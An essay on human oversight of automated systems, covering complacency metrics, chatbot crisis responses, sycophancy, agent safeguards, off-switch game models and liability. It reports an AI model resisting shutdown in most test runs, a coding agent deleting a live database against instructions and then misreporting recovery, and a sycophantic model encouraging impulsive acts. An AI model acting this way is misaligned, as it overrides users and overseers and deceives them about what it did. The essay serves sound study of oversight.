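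The useful measure of over-reliance is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that people reject. If a team normally catches 90% of errors, it takes about 30 errors to detect reliably that the rate has fallen to 70%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 30 errors take about 1,500 decisions to appear. Testers can reach 30 much sooner by planting errors, but these should resemble real failures, because users may otherwise learn to recognise the fakes and check everything else less carefully.

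Other signs can appear earlier:

- People accept difficult cases as quickly as easy ones, or faster than anyone could read the evidence.
- They stop opening the source documents, raw readings or images behind a recommendation.
- They accept answers marked as uncertain as often as answers marked as confident.
- They copy the machine's wording into their own reports, including its mistakes.
- Their unaided performance falls during practice sessions or when the machine is out of service.

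None of these signs proves complacency on its own. An expert may recognise a case in two seconds, and people may stop opening documents because the summary has improved. A reviewer should compare each person with their own earlier record on similar cases, then check whether their catch rate has also fallen. Very frequent rejections deserve the same scrutiny, because people who reject right answers as often as wrong ones have also stopped checking.

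## When a chatbot's user is deciding in distress

When a distressed person asks a chatbot for help with a decision about their own life, often nobody knows the right answer, so testers can't count the errors people catch. The chatbot usually has only the person's words to go on, and a crime writer's research can look just like a real plan. The person can leave at any moment, so a clumsy intervention may end the conversation. The decision may harm only the person making it, which weakens the case for overruling them. An ordinary chatbot also can't take over, because it can only reply or alert someone.

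Suppose one user is thinking about suicide. A second has seen their savings fall by a fifth and wants to sell everything tonight. A third is furious with a colleague and tells an AI agent, a program that can send email and change files on its own, to send a resignation letter and delete the team's shared folder. The first user's decision could be fatal, and the second's might be sensible. In the third case, the agent would do the damage itself, so it can prevent the damage by not acting.

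OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best figures on how many users are in crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. Journalists were still using the estimates in September 2026, when ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI produced the estimates with software that allows some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. The figures don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse.

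### What happens when a chatbot detects a crisis

OpenAI uses software to scan chats for signs of danger, but a request can look harmless until someone reads it beside a message from the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in several later conversations.

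OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy to users in distress and encourage them to seek help. ChatGPT may also pass emotional messages, one at a time, to a more careful model, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced. It refers people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to a directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first but break its own rules many messages later.

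Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The contact must first accept the role. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

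An hour is a long time if someone is in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to call emergency services themselves in that case, but the alert contains very little information about how urgent the danger is.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get similar alerts after human review, unless they opt out. In *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its parental controls announcement, OpenAI argued that it is better to alert a parent needlessly than to stay silent. The company was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

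OpenAI treats threats to other people differently. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can ban the account, and the company notifies the police if the danger seems credible and imminent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence.

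In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from giving a violent user further help, but it may also cut off someone who could still be persuaded not to act. Anthropic also uses software to detect signs of suicidal thinking and show a banner with local helplines.

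### What outsiders have tested

Chatbots handle explicit danger better than hints. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated most dangerous, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, the chatbots' behaviour did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. The study also tested only single questions, and OpenAI had found its safeguards weakest in long conversations.

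Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, similarly found in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders and psychosis.

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. The assessment found that the new version failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

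In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited the several hours that linking takes to become active. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI's objection could explain some of the missing alerts, but not those on the accounts linked for longer. A fair retest would wait a few days after linking, then vary the seriousness of the messages and the length of the account's history, because an alert that needs weeks of history is of little use to a parent in a sudden crisis.

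OpenAI's own tests show progress, but how much is unclear. The company reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the starting point, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Clinicians also agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so any score depends partly on who is judging.

None of these tests measured whether users came to less harm, but a 2019 experiment came closer. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock randomly assigned distressed users of a peer-support app to receive either a list of crisis services or help with their reasons for not using one, such as a fear of what would happen on the call. A few hours later, the second group was 23% more likely to report having used a service. The result relied on self-reports, but it suggests that repeating a phone number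 is a weak intervention.

### When the chatbot agrees too readily

A chatbot can also fail a distressed user by reinforcing a judgement it should question. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. It can arise in training because companies use people's ratings of replies to improve their models, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it. The company later acknowledged that the update had encouraged users' anger and impulsive actions, and that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour.

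Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such agreement in 2025. They first gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer about half the time. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with either an agreeable chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies better and were more willing to use it again.

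The experiment compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may have come from one of them helping users by challenging them. It also measured intentions a few minutes later, not whether anyone apologised. But it used people's own disputes, and users preferred the chatbot that made them less conciliatory, so a company that judged its models by user satisfaction would tend to choose the wrong one.

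Training a chatbot to sound warmer may make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, then asked them questions with known answers. The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and about 12 points higher when the user expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. These were experimental versions, so the figures don't apply to any particular product, but they suggest that a designer who makes a chatbot more comforting should check that it remains as accurate with unhappy users as with calm ones.

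A chatbot could make a mistake by either agreeing with the investor who wants to sell everything or automatically reassuring them. Daniel Elkind and colleagues studied more than 600,000 US brokerage accounts and found that about 31% of investors who sold in a panic never returned to risky investments. A hasty sale is therefore harder to reverse than it looks, but those investors weren't necessarily wrong to sell, since some may have learned that they couldn't tolerate the risk. A chatbot can ask when the person will need the money and what has changed apart from the price. If they need some of it within a year, selling that part may be sensible even though they are frightened.

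### Protection, privacy and the fear of being reported

Protecting someone against their wishes is easiest to justify when their life is at risk and the crisis may pass. In 2002 David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people treated after harming themselves. Even in studies that followed people for more than nine years, only about 7% had died by suicide. Many of those who had wanted to die presumably stopped wanting to, so an intervention can serve what the person would want later. This argument is much weaker for the investor, who may never see the sale as a mistake.

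Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, as Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT* reports. It gives privacy more weight for adults. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Therapists are generally allowed to break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, and many US states require them to protect people a patient threatens.

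But people who fear the consequences of speaking may say nothing. Melanie Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% feared practical consequences, most often being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would have been more honest if that threat had been smaller or easier to predict. The study included only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how many patients hide them.

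Laura Reiley wrote in the New York Times in 2025 that her daughter Sophie had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts while hiding them from her therapist. ChatGPT urged her to get professional help, but it had no way to alert anyone, and Sophie later died by suicide. An alert might have saved her, but she might also have hidden her thoughts from ChatGPT if she had known it could send one.

Civil-liberties groups add that the emergency response can be dangerous. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Washington, D.C., in 2023 for sending police instead of health workers to most mental-health emergencies. Detection on this scale also means strangers read some private conversations of people who were never in danger. Sending armed police should require much stronger evidence than alerting a friend, because a needless police visit can do far more harm.

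Setting the threshold for telling the police too high can be disastrous when other people are at risk. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that reviewers had considered telling the police but found no "credible and imminent planning". The company now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. To show whether the new threshold is right, OpenAI would need to publish how many referrals proved groundless and how many attackers it missed, as well as the total number of referrals.

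Trusted Contact avoids much of the dispute over adults because users consent to it in advance. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that people in her focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman notes that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may stop them from naming anyone. The feature was also hard to find. NPR's reporters saw no mention of it when they opened a new account, it did not work in voice mode, and ChatGPT initially responded that it had no such feature. OpenAI would not tell NPR how many people had signed up. Offering it to every new user would take little effort and leave the choice with them.

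### An angry instruction to an agent

An angry person used to have to write a letter or find and delete files themselves, and might cool down while doing it. An agent can do these things in seconds, so its designer may need to restore some of the delay.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | Nothing | A regretted act may be permanent | The step is easy to undo, or waiting is dangerous |
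| Ask again | Slips and some impulsive acts | People learn to click "yes" without reading | The step is costly to undo but the user may have good reasons |
| Delay the irreversible step | Acts the user regrets within minutes or hours | The user may miss a real deadline | The step is permanent and waiting does little harm |
| Refuse | Serious harm, even if the user insists | The agent may be wrong, and the user may do it by hand | The step would seriously harm others, or the user has no right to order it |

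Asking people to reconsider has a small but measurable effect. In 2022, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico reported a randomised experiment on Twitter in which some users were prompted to reconsider before posting a reply that software judged offensive. Those users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt, partly because they wrote fewer in the following weeks. Most angry users will therefore probably confirm an instruction if the agent only asks whether they are sure. A question that includes the consequence, such as "Eleven people use this folder. Delete it for all of them?", might work better, but a designer should test it.

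A delay gives the feeling time to fade. In the experiment mentioned earlier, provoked anger no longer affected decisions after ten minutes, though anger from a feud at work may last for months. Suppose senders would regret 1 angry email in 20, and a ten-minute hold would stop half of those. By the formula for overrides, the hold is worthwhile if a regretted email does more than about 38 times the harm of a needless wait. That probably justifies holding a resignation letter, but not a rude reply about lunch.

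The agent can treat each part of the instruction differently. It could draft the resignation letter immediately but wait ten minutes before sending it, with a visible button to cancel. If the user has the authority to remove the folder, the agent could move it to a recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days. If the folder belongs to the team and the user lacks that authority, the agent should refuse to remove it, however calm the user sounds.

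An agent should therefore delay a step because it is hard to undo, not because the user sounds upset. Someone escaping a violent partner may write in panic and need the agent to change passwords and move money immediately. An agent that slowed down because of the panic could put them in danger. Even a rule based on how hard a step is to undo needs an exception for emergencies like this one.

Agents can misjudge what is permanent. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, despite his instructions not to change anything. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Engineers should therefore list the irreversible actions in advance and enforce the delay in separate software, so that the delay doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

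An angry user will probably skip any delay that takes one click to skip. People who know their own temper could instead, while calm, choose a fixed delay for certain actions, much as F-22 pilots set a minimum altitude before they need it. The agent would then enforce the user's own earlier decision, but it would do so even if they had a good reason to change their mind.

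## Who has the last word, and who answers for the result

A person's unclear thinking can be a good reason for a machine to step in. But it could also become an excuse for overruling almost anyone, since people who object to a decision are often upset about it. A patient who refuses treatment in tears may still understand the treatment well. If a machine treats every angry objection as a sign of confusion, it will be more likely to dismiss the people who are trying hardest to correct it.

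### When the machine should ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a simple mathematical model. In the model, a machine built to do what is best for a person has only an uncertain estimate of what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person approve or stop it.

Suppose the machine estimates that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judged correctly would approve the plan when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so asking them would be worth 8. A person who errs with probability e will sometimes stop a good plan or approve a bad one, so asking is worth

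0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third, so the machine should ask someone who errs 10% of the time (6.8) but not someone who errs half the time (2).

More generally, if the plan has probability p of being good, with a gain of G if it is good and a loss of L if it is bad, asking is better than acting when

e < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L).

The more confident the machine is, the more reliable a person must be for it to make sense to let them switch it off. If the machine's confidence, p, rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the limit on the person's error rate, e, falls from 33% to less than 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.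 A frightened adult is usually far more reliable than a toddler, but a designer can't use the model to work out how much more.

A single error rate is also too crude for emotional people, who may make one kind of mistake more often than another. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the person err at different rates on good and bad plans. If a frightened person stops half of the good plans and approves 5% of the bad ones, asking is worth 3.8, slightly less than acting. If an angry person stops 5% of the good plans and approves half of the bad ones, asking is worth 5.6, so the machine should ask. These rates are invented, but they show why a designer needs to know which mistakes an emotion causes.

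The model also leaves out any loss from waiting for an answer. If that loss is 3 in the same units, the limit on e falls from 33% to about 8%. A machine with only seconds left will therefore seldom have reason to ask, even if the person is fairly reliable.

### When the machine misjudges the person or the stakes

Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, but the machine estimates 40% from their racing pulse. By its figures, acting at once is worth 4 on average and asking only 3.2, so it acts, although asking would actually have been worth 6.8. Now suppose the machine is also wrong about the stakes, and a bad outcome is worth −100 rather than the −20 it assumes. It still acts because its figures haven't changed, but acting is now worth −12 on average, while asking would have been worth 5.2.

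Making the machine less confident helps only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is of little use. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that their result holds only if the machine already aims at the person's good, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

Researchers disagree about how obedient a machine should be. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that when people make mistakes, a machine that infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order. But the proof assumes the machine has the right model of the person. In simulations, a machine whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A machine whose model included irrelevant things was more obedient than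 necessary but still did well.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the machine should begin by obeying all orders while checking whether its model of the user can explain them. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. They conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience. For a system meant for emergencies, this trial period should include orders given under pressure, since a model that fits a calm user may not fit the same user when frightened.

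Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that even this gives too little protection against programming errors. In one of his examples, a machine has a 10% chance of containing an error that makes it treat a terrible outcome as a good one. The faulty machine ignores shutdown orders, and in 5% of all cases this causes a loss of 50. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever orders the person gives. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But hard-coding also fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the order works.

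Sometimes a machine should act without asking, even when the person it would ask never errs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who knows which version of an operating system is running and a machine that knows which version its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new version, but new code crashes the old one. If the machine always asks before running code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. If the two shared all their information, one of them could make the decision alone, but in an emergency there may be no time for that.

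A designer can reasonably use these calculations to decide when a machine should ask for approval. But they should not determine whether the machine obeys an order to stop, because it would then obey only when it already rated the person as reliable.

### Overriding an action and resisting shutdown

When Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up, it overrides one action for a few seconds, under conditions that people agreed on beforehand. Engineers can still change its limits or remove it, which a machine that resisted correction would prevent. An override can therefore be acceptable even when the pilot can't cancel it, as long as someone with proper authority can change or withdraw the system later.

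In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) similarly argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. He also reviews the evidence that current AI resists shutdown. In the most thorough study he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs.

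Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad considers the test weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because it put no one at risk and unclear instructions explain much of the result. The criticism is fair, but a 2% failure rate would be far too high for an emergency stop, so engineers should build the stop outside the model.

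### What developers say about human authority

The principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models address human control. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

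Human authority in this scheme therefore differs from the user's authority. A developer could impose a ten-minute delay that an angry user can't remove, and the model would still be following human instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Harder examples would be useful here, because it is unclear what a model should do when a distressed user insists on something they may regret.

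Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that the company uses in training its Claude models. Under the version published that January, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to avoid correction or shutdown. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

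These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weak evidence of what a model will do under pressure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude may not always live up to it, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A hospital or an air force should ask which principles apply to the model it is buying, then test how the model responds to conflicting orders.

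### Limits that a pilot cannot remove

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the Airbus A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the plane deliberately and had probably been suffering from a psychotic depressive episode. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier, but nobody had told the airline.

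The aircraft was working normally and the mountains were on the map, so software like Auto GCAS could probably have prevented the crash. But the co-pilot could have disabled any system that had an off switch in the cockpit. This is the strongest argument for a limit that pilots can't remove, since passengers have no other protection once the only person at the controls wants to crash.

A reported attack on 30 September 2026 raises the same issue. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) reports that the co-pilot of a flydubai flight to Israel attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. The captain got the door open, passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed in Saudi Arabia. AeroSillage's *Flydubai FZ1073* (2026) describes the presence of two off-duty flydubai pilots on board as decisive.

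The investigators gave no motive when they announced their findings on the attack. They allege that the co-pilot planned to seize control and target Ben Gurion Airport, according to Pavithran, in *flydubai incident*, but this is not a court's verdict. On 2 October, Corry (2026), in *UAE to launch first of four separate investigations into FlyDubai cockpit drama*, described a great deal of speculation and very few verifiable facts. *Flydubai-Copilot galt vor Cockpit-Angriff als Sicherheitsrisiko* reports that Oman Air had earlier regarded the co-pilot as a security risk. If so, better vetting might have prevented the attack without any new software. Nothing published so far shows that he acted out of fear, anger or mental illness.

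An attack on an airport would also be harder for software to stop than a descent into mountains, because the software has to let aircraft descend towards runways. And if it had to select which pilot's commands to follow, it would need to identify the attacker.

The main argument against limits that pilots can't remove is that the machine may be wrong. With no way to switch off MCAS, the 737 MAX crews would have had even less chance of recovering. Attackers could also take over the machine. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a motorway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Designers can't foresee every emergency either. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the captain landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived. Software that allowed landings only at airports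 would have interfered with that landing.

Pilots deliberately crashed at least two airliners in the 2010s, a decade with more than 300 million airline flights. By a rough estimate, if a limit that pilots couldn't remove had caused even one extra fatal crash per 100 million flights, it would probably have killed more people than it saved. Ground-avoidance software also mostly protects pilots who are disoriented or unconscious, and who are not trying to switch it off.

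The case for a limit that pilots can't remove is therefore narrow. Such a limit might cover a steady descent towards high ground, far from any runway, when the engines are working and independent sensors agree. Letting controllers on the ground cancel it would help if the sensors failed, but the radio link would give hackers a way in.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard.

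The amendments that delayed the Act's high-risk rules also delayed Article 14, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws and excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern many of the machines that override people in emergencies.

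The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. If a weapon can't keep to the time and area its operators intended, it must end the attack or get further input from them.

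In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, set up no way to check compliance, and did not cover the warnings that lead to such a decision. A president who had five minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system would be in control, but might have little chance of finding the error without background knowledge like Stanislav Petrov's.

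### Who takes the blame

When a person makes a wrong decision with a machine's advice, investigators can fault them for ignoring the advice or for following it despite their duty to check it. That makes the person easier to blame than the many people who designed, bought and approved the machine.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving AI advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, people held the doctor less liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the liability they assigned. Real juries hear evidence and deliberate, so their verdicts may differ. But a worried doctor could reasonably conclude that it is legally safer to follow AI advice to provide standard care, even when they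 suspect the advice is wrong.

In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. People blamed the driver more than the car. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

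The Uber crash in Arizona fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber's own choices had also contributed to the crash. Courts sometimes hold people higher in the organization responsible. After the mid-air collision at Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, for failings that had left one controller working alone.

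In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that human-in-the-loop policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". EU data protection law can add to the incentive. Some rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might add a person who approves everything to avoid those rights. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

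The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) points out that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control what happens. This suggests testing whether oversight is real by checking that the person has all three. If a car gives its driver two seconds to take over and drivers need 2.7 seconds on average, the company should not be able to blame a driver who was too late. The designers should answer for the deadline they chose, and the company for the training and staffing it provided. The driver should answer for what they could reasonably have done, such as staying off the phone.

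The law is moving partly in this direction. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence. But the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and victims may still struggle to prove that a complex system was defective.

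### Agreeing in advance

People can limit the "not thinking clearly" excuse by deciding, while calm, when a machine may overrule them. The agreement should name the action the machine may block, the evidence it needs, how long the override lasts and who can cancel it. It should also say who reviews each intervention and who is liable for mistakes. The machine could then step in only if it had evidence that the agreed conditions had been met, and not on a general impression that the person was upset.

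Psychiatry offers some evidence that advance planning can help. People with serious mental illness can write a crisis plan while well, setting out the treatment they want if they relapse. In 2019 Emma Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five randomised trials and found that such plans reduced the risk of compulsory hospital admission by about a quarter. But many of these plans guide staff without binding the patient, so the result is weaker evidence for letting an AI enforce a person's earlier choice against their present wishes.

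Advance agreement works well for the F-22's minimum altitude. The pilot knows the danger, chooses the limit and almost never has a good reason to fly into the ground. Advance agreement would not have worked for Germanwings if it had depended on the co-pilot's consent, because someone planning a crash could refuse or lie. For airline pilots, the agreement has to be a condition of the job, which airlines, pilots' unions and regulators negotiate on behalf of passengers as well as crews.

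Petrov's case shows why it matters what such agreements cover. He was right to depart from his instructions, which were to report what the system showed. If Soviet leaders had agreed while calm to launch automatically after a satellite warning, their agreement could have started a nuclear war. An agreement is much safer if it authorises a machine to prevent or delay an irreversible act rather than commit one, though even a delay needs an exception for emergencies.

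People can also agree to something they don't understand. The manuals for the first 737 MAX crews did not describe MCAS, so the crews never knowingly accepted its authority. Before users sign an agreement that lets an AI intervene, they should experience both correct and needless interventions in a simulator.

A designer can test whether an agreement reflects what people want. One group would choose its own limits while calm, and another would receive the same limits without a choice. Both would then face simulated emergencies in which the machine was sometimes wrong. Researchers would count the errors the machine prevented and caused, and would ask people whether they still accepted the limits, both immediately afterwards and a week later. Anger during an intervention would not invalidate the agreement, since it exists for such moments. If many people still rejected the limits a week later,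 the designer should change them.
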